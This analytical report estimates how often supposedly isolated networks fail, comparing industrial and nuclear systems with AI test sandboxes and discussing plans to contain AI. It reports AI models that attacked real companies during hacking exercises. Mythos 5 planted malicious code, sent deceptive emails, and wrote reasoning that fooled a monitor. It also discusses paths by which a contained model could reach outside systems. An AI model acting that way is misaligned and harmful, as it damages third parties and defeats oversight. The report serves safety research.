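After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from many tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic already knew about all four when the search began, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that finding them had required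 the search.

Finding all four again is moderately reassuring. If the search had the same independent chance of catching each incident, that chance could still be as low as 47% (the lower 95% confidence limit), so the search could have missed about as many incidents as it found. The known incidents may also have been easier to catch, because Anthropic's staff designed the search knowing what those incidents looked like.

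A model's written reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested one of its standard monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. The large search did catch this incident, so its reviewer was harder to mislead, but it might have missed a similar incident with more persuasive reasoning.

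### What one in 23,500 measures

Six runs out of 141,006 is 0.0043%, or one in 23,501. The figure combines two quantities:

harmful crossings per run = share of runs with an open path × chance that a model in such a run breaks into a real system.

The first quantity on the right is the prevalence of isolation failures. Anthropic has published enough to calculate the product of the two quantities, but not either one separately. It describes the 141,006 as runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", which might mean that the path was open in all of them, or only that nobody could rule it out beforehand. The numbers of open runs in this table are invented, and every row is consistent with six harmful runs.

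| Runs with an open path | Share of the 141,006 | Harmful crossings per open run |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.4% | 1 in 100 |
| 6,000 | 4.3% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 141,006 | 100% | 1 in 23,500 |

Probably many more runs took place in open environments than caused harm. Most of the runs in open environments may have ended before the model looked for a way out, since a model that finds the flag where the tester hid it doesn't need to look further. In two of the four incidents, the target had become unreachable, and in a third, the model had attacked its target without success for about 1,800 actions.

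Anthropic also counted only runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to somebody's system. If a model reached the internet but only read a web page, that would be a crossing, but it would not be among the six. So the figure understates crossings as well as open paths.

The seventh run can't be added to the six, because it came from outside the 141,006 and Anthropic has not published how many transcripts its first review missed. Dividing seven by 481 million would be misleading, because the larger total includes many runs that had nothing to do with hacking and may have had no open path. The result would be one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the original rate.

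The 95% confidence interval is one in 64,000 to one in 11,000 if the six runs were independent events, but four of them were attempts at the same exercise and ended in attacks on the same company. If Anthropic ran this exercise 1,000 times and each run had an independent one in 23,500 chance of doing harm, the chance of four or more harmful runs would be about one in 7.6 million. Something about the exercise must have made harm much more likely, and the obvious candidates are the open connection and the real company with the matching name.

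Counting the three incidents instead of the six runs gives a rate of one in 47,000, with an interval from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. Even this interval is too narrow, because all three incidents depended on one partner's mistake.

### One fault in four companies' tests

Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular notified OpenAI, whose models had also been able to reach the internet during exercises that should have been isolated. OpenAI (2026) reported that an invented target's name matched a real domain and that a model had broken into the real website through a basic security flaw. In early August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had compromised an outside system during Irregular's tests (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

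Google's case came out last. On 18 September the company confirmed that its Gemini model had got into the protected systems of three companies in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one run and in two others used credentials left in public code repositories. Google said the model stopped when it determined that the systems belonged to real companies.

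Irregular then confirmed that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). This is a common-cause failure, like the contractor's faulty template in the earlier example of 60 plants. Another hundred thousand runs in the same environments would have shown more about how models behave once the path is open, but almost nothing about how often other companies leave one open.

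Answering the second question requires counting environments or the companies that build them. If the four developers had used ten outside testing companies between them and only Irregular had left a path open, the failure rate would be one in ten, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 45%. The developers have not published the real number of companies.

Adding up the developers' totals could also count some victims twice. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe an invented company whose name matched a real one, so their models may have attempted the same exercise and attacked the same site. Opus 4.7 found accounts there with names such as "ctf@example.com" ("CTF" stands for capture the flag), and Anthropic suspects that other AI models created them.

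Constantin argues that four developers independently losing control of four models would be evidence of what the models can do, whereas one misconfigured environment is a problem of managing a supplier. She is right that one mistake by Irregular caused the incidents, but they happened at different times, with Anthropic's alone spread over several months. Each developer had its own chance to catch the mistake, but apparently none of the four noticed it until Anthropic went looking. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, watched the logs in real time, or read more than a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

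At least four developers were affected. On 7 August an Irregular spokesperson declined to tell Martin whether the problem had reached any other clients, and the Google case became public six weeks later. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google had known since the end of July but felt that the breaches did not require public disclosure. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google had been one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse. Anyone counting public cases in August would have assumed that Google was unaffected.

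According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Commission's powers over such tests are disputed. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue a research exemption in EU law covers the tests.

### Misconfigurations at Anthropic and METR

Anthropic, like Irregular, had faulty test environments. In August it ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, including many that did not involve hacking. It found "various sandboxing misconfigurations that models made use of", none of which led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. It found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary of its sandbox software to reach outside resources.

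Anthropic does not say how many evaluations it checked, how many of these misconfigurations it found, or what the models did with them. Some may have given a model unintended access only to a file or service inside the sandbox, not to another network. Still, the finding counts against the idea that Irregular was unusually careless, because a developer with far more staff and a strong reason to avoid this kind of mistake made it too.

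The only percentage Anthropic has published about faulty environments is for training environments. During a month-long freeze in the spring, it flagged over 10% of the environments in which it was training models. The problems included broken tasks, loopholes that let a model score well by cheating, and misconfigurations, so the share with a network connection that nobody knew of could be anywhere from zero to about 10%. The figure suggests how quickly faults accumulate when a company builds environments faster than its staff can check them, which Anthropic says was happening at the time.

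METR also checked its own evaluations and reported at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties during them (METR, 2026). It promised a more detailed update, but none appears in its list of publications, whose newest entry is dated 5 November.

The rule of three can't yet give an upper limit for the scan, because METR did not publish the number of runs. If the scan covered 10,000 runs, the limit would be 0.03%, or one in 3,300. But if METR's environments were exactly as risky as the ones Anthropic reviewed, METR would have had about a 65% chance of finding nothing in 10,000 runs, so a clean result would not show that it isolates its tests better.

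METR's staff were surprised twice more in 2026, both times by outsiders getting in. In March a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud machine that was supposed to admit only people who logged in through Google. A software flaw disabled the login without warning and left the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker stole a key to public AI models and used about $600,000 worth of computing over three weeks. The heavy use and strange error messages did not look suspicious because METR runs such large evaluations.

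In May an independent security researcher found a bug in METR's public transcript viewer that gave access to unpublished data. METR had meant the viewer's database to hold only results from less sensitive models, but some sensitive material had ended up there by accident. METR found no sign that attackers had used the bug. Its staff had been wrong about both whether outsiders could reach unpublished data and what the database held, even though METR lists strong network isolation among its security principles.

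### Working isolation and intended access

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, from the same summer, does not belong in a count of systems wrongly believed to be isolated. The models defeated isolation that was working, as Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) describes, so the incident is evidence of how strong a barrier has to be.

The second incident happened at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which gave models internet access on purpose. AISI explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it wanted them to be able to download tools as a human attacker would. The prompt named the simulated networks that the models could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the models could use the open internet. In a small number of runs, they used it to act against real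 people and systems. Martin reports that Mythos 5 invented online personas, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to the project's developers.

AISI identified 19 such events, two of which involved an OpenAI model. The people in charge knew about the path but misjudged what would cross it, as probably happened at Gundremmingen. Better isolation would have prevented the harm, but AISI had decided not to isolate the tests.

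The tests began on 25 July, and AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July. According to OpenAI, staff contained the activity within about an hour. By contrast, the open path in Irregular's environments had gone unnoticed for about six months. AISI had reason to monitor outbound traffic because it expected some, whereas people who believe a network is sealed may see no point in monitoring it. Other differences, such as the scale of what the models did, could also explain the difference in detection time.

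### Operational failure or misalignment

Anthropic has changed its mind about what caused its incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as part of the simulation. By the end of August it blamed both poor operational security and the models' behaviour.

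In September Anthropic went further and called the behaviour misaligned, because the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also conceded that its July claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, because they relied only on what Claude wrote.

The evidence against Mythos 5 is the most detailed. Researchers took each result the model had received during its run and showed it separately to other copies of the model. These copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet.

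The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing its package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only a direct statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

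In its July report, Anthropic noted that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, and suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. Researchers also replayed that moment, and the model backed off within its next ten actions only 5.5% of the time. This undercuts Anthropic's suggestion, because the original outcome may have been lucky.

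Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but assumed the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. In replays, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. For this model, a clearer prompt might have prevented the harm even with the internet connection open.

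Google and Irregular see the incidents as less serious. Google said it did not consider Gemini's behaviour misalignment, according to Xinhua. Irregular's spokesperson stressed that the models had not escaped a sandbox or done anything sophisticated, which Martin found hard to reconcile with how far Mythos 5 went. Constantin argues that a model that behaves aggressively in what it understands to be an exercise is doing what it was asked to do.

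That defence fits Gemini reasonably well if it did stop once it identified the companies, but it fits Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 badly, because one continued after recognising a real company and the other disregarded strong evidence. Anthropic's revision is more persuasive than its first account because it is based on experiments and makes the company's product look worse. However, the experiments replay runs from partway through, so the model may just continue what it was already doing, and Anthropic considers its evidence from inside the models only weakly suggestive.

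METR is investigating the incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff. The initial agreement covered eight weeks and allowed for an extension. METR's list of publications up to 5 November contains no report on the incidents.

The two explanations are compatible. In the formula for harmful crossings, Irregular's mistake determined how many runs had an open path, and the models' behaviour determined how often an open path led to harm. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But a model that stopped to check whether it had permission would have done less damage through the same open path.

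Behaviour also varies a great deal between models. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Both rates are thousands of times higher than one in 23,500, partly because every simulated attempt combined an impossible task with an apparent way out. That combination was presumably rare in real tests, so the rate of harm could rise sharply if more exercises broke down, even with the same number of open paths.

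## What the cases share, where they differ, and the rates they support

None of the seven bodies of evidence has all the data needed to calculate a failure rate. Inspectors rarely recorded whether operators believed their systems were isolated, scans can't detect this, and armed forces don't publish how many classified networks they have.

| Evidence | Systems examined | What operators believed | Share or number failing | Route | Time unnoticed | Found by |
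|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US site inspections to 2011 | Hundreds of control networks | Mostly unrecorded | All had a path | Links to the business network | Not reported | Government inspectors |
| Internet-wide scans, 2026 | Most public IPv4 addresses | Unknown | About 134,000 exposed hosts | Direct internet connection, often through a mobile modem | Often years | Outside researchers |
| Checks with owners in Japan | 317 exposed devices | Most knew the device was online | Owners unaware of 1% to 22% | Remote-management web pages | Not reported | Outside researchers |
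| Nuclear plants | About 9,900 reactor-years | A firewall or air gap kept outsiders out | Two known crossings | A consultant's line; probably USB sticks | Unclear, possibly years | Plant staff |
| Military networks | Secret | Outsiders could not get in | Two known breaches | A USB drive; a leftover connector | Unknown | The NSA, in the American case |
| Removable media | 17 malware toolkits | An air gap kept malware out | Number of networks unknown | USB drives | Up to five years in one case | Antivirus companies |
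| AI evaluations | 141,006 runs | Models had no internet access | Six harmful runs; open paths unknown | Misconfigured environments | About six months | The developer |

In many of these cases somebody knew about the path, but somebody else, often at a different company, vouched for the isolation. A consultant used the line into Davis-Besse, a technician presumably plugged in the South Korean connector, and somebody installed the gas company's two monitoring links. Irregular's test environments are an exception, since apparently nobody at either company knew they were open.

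The operators had also relied on the isolation without testing it thoroughly. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, describes similar confidence among industrial security chiefs surveyed by the SANS Institute, a security training company. All of them expected their plants to keep running if an intruder took over the whole office network, and 38% thought the control systems could run indefinitely while cut off from everything else. Only 14% reported routine technical tests. The 696 practitioners in the main survey were less confident, with 15% saying they could safely run critical processes by hand for more than 48 hours and 40% saying they didn't know. The sample of chiefs was small, and these questions are about coping after a disconnection. But a plant that has never deliberately disconnected its control network has missed a good chance to find out what is attached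 to it.

### Why the figures differ so much

The inspectors found a path at every plant they assessed, yet if the world has ten million controllers or more, about 1% or fewer are exposed. Both figures can describe the same plants. Suppose a waterworks has 500 controllers and 11 links between its control and office networks, and one controller at a distant pump has a mobile modem. An inspector would record a plant with a path, while a scanner would find one exposed controller. If every waterworks in the country were like this one, inspectors would report paths at 100% of plants, and scanners would report that 0.2% of controllers were exposed.

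People do confuse connections to the internet with connections to the business network. IT-Online published a list of myths by a Kaspersky Lab manager, which says the average control system has 11 direct connections to the internet. The number is probably McGurk's, but he was counting connections to the business network.

Crossings are rarer than paths because something has to find and use the path, and harm is rarer still. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports a SANS survey in which 22% of 330 respondents said their organisation had had a security incident in its control systems in a 12-month period. Of those incidents, 40% disrupted operations and 8% put physical safety or reliability at risk. The 8% is equivalent to less than 2% of all respondents. Regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half the financial losses and safety risks, so the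 chance of a crossing and the chance of harm can vary separately.

The comparison also depends on the unit of time. The AI tests had a lower failure rate per run (six harmful runs in 141,006, or 0.004%) than nuclear plants had per reactor-year (two known crossings in 9,900, or 0.02%), but a run is much shorter than a year. Anthropic reports that its harmful runs each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. If the other runs were as long, the 141,006 runs add up to between 160 and 550 years, with one harmful run every 27 to 91 years. Nuclear plants have had one known crossing about every 5,000 reactor-years, so the AI tests would have failed roughly 50 to 200 times as often over the same amount of time.

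That comparison is rough. Most runs were probably shorter than the ones in which a model got stuck and looked elsewhere, which would widen the gap. On the other hand, Anthropic could search transcripts of its runs, while nuclear operators may have left most of their incidents unreported.

### Routes into control systems

The oldest count of routes comes from *The Myths and Facts behind Cyber Security Risks for Industrial Control Systems* (Byres and Lowe, 2004), which analysed an incident database at the British Columbia Institute of Technology. The records came from public reports and from companies that shared their own incidents in return for access to the database. The institute had investigated 41 incidents and discarded seven as hoaxes or urban legends, leaving 34. The paper's percentages for entry points imply the following counts.

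| Origin | Entry point | Incidents | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Business network | 6 | 43% |
| Internal | Operator's control screen | 4 | 29% |
| Internal | Physical access to equipment | 3 | 21% |
| Internal | Laptop | 1 | 7% |
| External | Internet | 9 | 36% |
| External | Dial-up modem | 5 | 20% |
| External | Unknown remote route | 3 | 12% |
| External | VPN | 2 | 8% |
| External | Phone company's network | 2 | 8% |
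| External | Wireless system | 2 | 8% |
| External | Trusted third party's connection | 1 | 4% |
| External | Wide-area control (SCADA) network | 1 | 4% |

The incidents in the table add up to 39, five more than the number of usable incidents. Byres and Lowe don't explain the difference, but they may have counted some incidents once for each entry point.

Of the 22 external incidents with a known route, 13 (59%) entered by a route other than the internet. An internet scan for exposed controllers would have missed the dial-up modems and wireless systems. The Slammer worm alone used four routes into control systems: the consultant's line at Davis-Besse, a VPN at an electricity company, a laptop at a petroleum site and a dial-up modem at a paper mill. Closing one of these routes would not have protected an operator against the other three.

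The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the internet's share runs from 18% to 57%. Underreporting is a more serious problem. People who ran databases of business crime told the researchers that such databases typically capture fewer than one event in ten. The institute had collected ten incidents for 2003, so Byres and Lowe inferred that industry was having at least 100 a year. Some routes may also be easier to notice than others, since a worm that floods a network attracts more attention than a contractor's login.

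Outsiders caused 31% of the 13 incidents up to 2000 and 70% of about 20 incidents from 2001 to 2003. Byres and Lowe suggest that worms were one reason, because a worm attacks whatever it reaches, including control systems that nobody had targeted. Chance alone would rarely produce a change this large, but a change in which incidents companies reported could, because it is easier to admit to being hit by a famous worm than to being attacked by a disgruntled employee.

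The SANS surveys cover more recent incidents but give less detail about the intruder's route. In the 2025 survey, about 70 respondents reported an incident, and half of those incidents involved unauthorised access from outside (95% confidence interval about 38% to 62%). Ransomware was involved in 38%, and the categories overlap. The "unauthorised access" category doesn't specify which link the intruder used. OPSWAT (2025), a security company that sponsored the survey, says the access often came through third-party remote maintenance, but gives no percentage. If that is right, maintenance links matter at least as much now as modems did in 2004.

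Christopher reports that 31% of the respondents had no formal central inventory of their active remote-access points, or no inventory at all, which is a better indication of what operators don't know. An organisation without such an inventory may have no unknown maintenance links, but it has little basis for ruling them out.

Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reports that the two most common types of incident in the 2026 survey were ransomware and the compromise of logins shared between the office and control networks, each at 31%. An intruder with such a login can get through a firewall that is working as intended, and an inspector tracing cables would not find this route.

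Earlier SANS surveys don't give a usable trend. Security Magazine reports that in 2022, 35% of respondents who had experienced a breach named an engineering workstation as an initial route, almost double the previous year's share. CPO Magazine's *When IT Becomes the Threat* reports another survey in which 58% named a compromise of office IT. An intruder could easily reach an engineering workstation through the office network, so the same attack could fit both answers.

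People choose whether to answer these surveys, and those who do probably work at organisations that take security seriously. Such organisations may have fewer incidents but notice a larger share of them. In 2022, 35% of all respondents didn't know whether anyone had compromised their organisation. The share reporting an incident rose from 22% in 2025 to 34% in 2026, but the number of respondents also doubled, so a different mix of companies could explain part of the rise.

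Removable media barely appear in any of these counts. The 2004 table has one laptop, while all 17 toolkits for attacking air-gapped systems that ESET studied used USB drives. This is most likely because the databases and surveys mainly cover connected plants, where an intruder can use the network. If an operator removes the network links, drives and laptops will probably account for a larger share of the remaining crossings.

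### Intended and accidental links

People installed most of the links in these cases for a purpose, such as collecting readings or servicing equipment. Others were accidental, as with the login service that was also reachable through a second network card, the control room Wi-Fi that had the same name as the office's, and Irregular's test environments.

Accidental links may be common in industry. *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a security company found game consoles, streaming sticks and cars on hospital and industrial networks. The people who connected them presumably wanted to play games or watch films and did not know what else was on the network.

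Forescout, a security vendor, examined a larger dataset of 47,700 network segments, the subdivisions into which companies split their networks. *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that only 13% of the segments with industrial devices contained nothing else. Forescout measured how devices were mixed. Some operators surely knew about the mixture, but many may not have. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports another survey, in which 68% of critical-infrastructure leaders could not see every device connected to their networks.

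An auditor can often find an intended link by asking around, because there may be a contract, a phone bill or an engineer who uses it every week. An accidental link has no invoice and no user, so only a technical test will reliably find it. However, it is usually easier to close because nobody needs it. Irregular's chief executive says the company corrected its fault the same day. The Pentagon, by contrast, gave up its ban on USB drives after 15 months because staff needed them.

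A perfect map of connections would not have prevented the incidents at AISI or, probably, Gundremmingen, because the people in charge already knew about the paths but misjudged what would cross them.

### Who finds the failures

Outsiders discovered the problem in four of the seven rows of the first table. When the owner found it, something else had often prompted the search. Davis-Besse's staff noticed Slammer because it slowed their network, and Anthropic searched its transcripts because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own.

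Owners generally detected incidents far more quickly in the SANS surveys than in the first table's cases, where detection took months or years. In 2025, respondents detected 49% of incidents within a day of the compromise. They took more than a month to detect another 17%, and didn't know how long detection took for 13%. Zorz reports that the share detected within a day fell to 41% in 2026.

The two sets of figures measure different delays. The survey measures the time from an intrusion to its detection, but the path may have been open for years before the intrusion. At Davis-Besse, staff noticed the worm within hours, but the line it used had probably been there for at least 11 months. The survey also leaves out every incident that nobody had detected by the time of the questionnaire. Ransomware makes up a large share of the incidents, and the attackers reveal it themselves because they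 want to be paid. Half of the detected incidents came to light within a day, but that is no reason to expect an unknown path to be found as quickly.

Dedicated monitoring of control networks detected 38% of the incidents in the 2026 survey, more than any other method. In 2025 only 49% of respondents had monitoring designed for control systems, and only 18% said that it largely or fully covered their remote sites, where a contractor is most likely to have installed a mobile modem.

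### Estimated failure rates

The table gives estimates of how common isolation failures are among systems believed to be isolated. Each range is a judgement about where the true value probably lies, not a confidence interval.

| Class | Estimated prevalence | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary industrial sites | 30% to 90% | Inspection data, with a judgement about which sites inspectors see |
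| High-security sites, such as nuclear plants and classified military networks | 2% to 30% | Mostly judgement, with some support from known crossings at the low end |
| Software sandboxes used for AI tests | 1% to 10% | Judgement, guided by one shared fault and one developer's reviews |

For ordinary industrial sites, the low end of the range comes from Dragos. It found outside connections in a third of supposedly air-gapped networks in 2020, and in all of them in 2019. At remote pipeline sites, it found unknown or uncontrolled connections 30% of the time. The penetration testers found very few truly separate sites among clients claiming separation, which supports a higher figure.

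Comparing owners' reports with inspectors' findings also suggests a higher rate. Microsoft's *New research shows IoT and OT innovation is critical to business* (2021) reports a survey in which owners said that 51% of control networks were connected to the corporate network. Suppose inspectors would have found a connection at 98.5% of these networks, the lower limit that McGurk's record supports. Then 47.5% of all the networks were connected but reported as separate, which is 97% of those reported as separate.

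That 97% is too high to use without adjustment. The survey and the inspections were ten years apart and covered different companies, some respondents may not have known the answer, and inspectors may have counted links that an owner wouldn't. The top of the range is 90% because careful operators, who are less likely to call in an inspector, should bring the average down.

For high-security sites, the low end comes from the 1% of American reactors where Slammer is known to have entered the plant network. That figure probably understates the share with an unknown path. The high end rests on the assumption that trained staff, strict rules and older equipment make these sites better isolated than ordinary ones, which is plausible, but nobody has published inspections that would confirm it. Reactor protection systems, considered separately from the rest of the plant, may well have a rate below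 the low end.

The rate of crossings at nuclear plants, 0.02% to 0.9% per reactor per year, has somewhat better support, but there is no comparable figure for classified networks.

The estimate for sandboxes is the least well supported. Irregular's faulty setup affected tests at four developers, and Anthropic found misconfigurations in its own test environments, but neither company published how many environments it had checked. The high end of the estimate matches the share of training environments that Anthropic flagged for faults of any kind.

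The six harmful runs provide a rough check on the range. If 1% of the 141,006 runs had an open path, one in 235 of those runs did harm. If 10% had one, the rate is one in 2,350. Both rates are believable, so the check can't narrow the range, though it would have exposed an absurd one.

Sandboxes have the lowest range of rates, but they aren't necessarily the safest class. A power company might run the same control network for 20 years, while an AI developer may set up thousands of environments in a single year, each a new opportunity for a mistake.

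### How the risk accumulates

If each of *k* systems has a chance *p* of an isolation failure and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each system has a 2% chance of being connected (*p* = 2%) and an organisation has 50 of them (*k* = 50), the chance that at least one is connected is 1 − 0.98^50 = 1 − 0.364, or about 64%. The chance passes one half at 35 systems.

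| Chance of failure per system | 10 systems | 50 systems | 200 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

By the same formula, an organisation with 50 systems can keep the chance of any failure down to 5% only if each system's chance of failure is no more than about 0.1%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low takes about 3,000 inspections of similar systems that find no failures, which is 60 times the number of systems the organisation has.

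Failures are rarely fully independent, because systems share suppliers, templates and software. Suppose again that each of 50 systems has a 2% chance of failing, but that some or all of that chance comes from a single fault that would open every system at once.

| Source of the failures | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one | Chance that all 50 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate faults only | 1 | 64% | Practically zero |
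| Half separate, half shared | 1 | 40% | 1% |
| One shared fault only | 1 | 2% | 2% |

The average is the same in every row. Sharing makes it less likely that anything fails, but a single failure can affect every system. This may be better for someone who would be ruined by one breach, but worse for someone who could cope with one breach but not with 50. An organisation whose systems all depend on one template will usually see no failures, and may conclude that the template is sound even if it isn't.

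Shared causes of failure are clearly harmful when the systems are layers of protection around the same thing. If an intruder has to get through two barriers that are each open 2% of the time, and the barriers fail independently, both are open 0.04% of the time. If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause, the chance that both are open is 0.2% + (1.8%)², or about 0.23%, nearly six times as high. If all the failures come from a shared cause, the second barrier adds no protection.

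Byres and Lowe warned in 2004 that one fault could disable both a plant's main controls and the emergency system meant to protect the plant when those controls failed. Manufacturers had begun to build emergency systems from the same standard technology as the main controls, and to connect or even combine the two.

An operator may not be able to see the shared cause. Byres and Lowe describe an electricity company that controlled its substations over frame relay, a leased data service that it believed to be secure. The provider carried this traffic over the same backbone as ordinary internet traffic. When Slammer overwhelmed the backbone, the company's control messages could no longer reach the substations. The worm didn't have to enter the control network, and the company could not have discovered the dependence by inspecting its premises.

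Uncertainty about *p* has a similar effect to a shared cause, because an error in the estimate applies to every system at once. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0.2% or 3.8%, which averages 2%. The chance of at least one failure among 50 systems is then about 48% (the average of 10% and 86%), compared with 64% if *p* is exactly 2%. But the chance of five or more failures rises from 0.3% to about 2%.

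## What the rates mean for plans to contain AI

Plans to contain advanced AI models rely heavily on isolated networks. If even a few percent of those networks have a connection that nobody knows about, the plans also need safeguards that work when isolation fails, especially if the model inside is looking for a way out. AI developers added several such safeguards in the second half of 2026, but some of them make the developers' tests less realistic.

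### What the plans assume

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed how to restrict a very capable AI to answering questions, and in 2016 James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy treated containment as a computer security problem. These early "AI boxing" papers dealt with hypothetical systems, but developers now have security plans for real ones.

Much of the current planning builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) on how to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without restrictions. The report defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs at Level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at Level 5 (SL5).

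At SL5, a developer keeps the weights on a "completely isolated network", except for the copies that serve customers. But RAND's list of SL5 measures includes a strict limit on external connections to that network, which implies that the network has some. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so it does not rely on isolation alone. It considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024, and the 32 experts it interviewed disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

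Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) draft requirements for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, written for a task force that wants AI developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. In their design, developers build the most capable models on an air-gapped network and keep the weights in enclaves inside it. Each enclave is within a single building and runs only approved code, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it.

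If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to 1 megabit a second, copying the weights out would take 185 days, but sending a one-kilobyte message would take less than a hundredth of a second. The limit protects the weights well, but it would not stop a model from sending commands to an outside computer if the surrounding network had an unknown path out.

The design also deliberately includes paths for data. Transfers too large for the limit must travel on encrypted disks, and a single disk could carry as much as the link would send in six months. The rules for handling disks therefore matter at least as much as the limit. The air-gapped network may also span several sites, including offices, joined by encrypted links. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can secure long-distance links between enclaves against a capable state.

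Both plans are mainly about keeping thieves out. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that a misaligned model could act like a disloyal employee and expect many of the same defences to help, but they leave measures specific to this threat for later versions.

The planners know that isolation can fail. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists incorrect configuration and digital access to air-gapped networks among the possible routes of attack. RAND scored such routes by averaging experts' opinions of which attackers could use them, so the scores don't measure how often a developer leaves a path open by mistake.

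### The case for applying industrial rates to AI

Industrial networks acquire connections because people need to get things in and out of them. An AI laboratory probably has the same needs on a larger scale, because its researchers want new software and training data every week. If the laboratory is isolated, all of this has to be brought across the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues require staff to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it first, but they admit that nobody can yet reliably detect hostile content made by a sophisticated attacker.

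At OpenAI, the need for software has already created a path out of test environments. The environments had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service that supplied software packages, and the models got out mainly through this service during the Hugging Face incident. The service had roughly the same role as a plant's data historian, which exists because people on both sides of a boundary need it.

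Vendors are as hard to avoid in a data centre as in a factory. RAND's examples of past attacks include the one on the retailer Target, whose network intruders entered through the company that serviced its heating and air conditioning. AI data centres also need a lot of cooling equipment, which has to be maintained.

Remote work may be harder to give up in AI than in industry. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which is about protecting research ideas, warns that the highest levels of security could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Researchers who can easily find another job may not accept these restrictions for long. Even the chiefs on USS Manchester, who were under military discipline, would not go without the internet for a single deployment.

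Urgent repairs tempt staff to bypass isolation in both industrial plants and AI facilities. RAND's SL5 measures forbid staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in production. Engineers in the plants that Milne tested had bypassed controls for much less serious reasons.

AI companies also change their systems faster than most plants do. OpenAI notes that accidental gaps often come from human error or from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. A plant that replaces its controllers every 20 years has fewer chances to make such mistakes.

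Expertise doesn't reliably prevent unintended connections either. Irregular left its test environments open to the internet for months. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, and Thiergart and colleagues thank two other Irregular executives for their help. The company also didn't obviously lack money. It raised $80 million in September 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*.

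### The case against

AI developers have newer equipment than industrial operators. McGurk blamed part of the industrial problem on old machines that could not run modern security software. A new isolated data centre also has no old modems that contractors installed decades ago, and the company building it can list every device as it arrives and remove the wireless hardware, as Thiergart and colleagues require.

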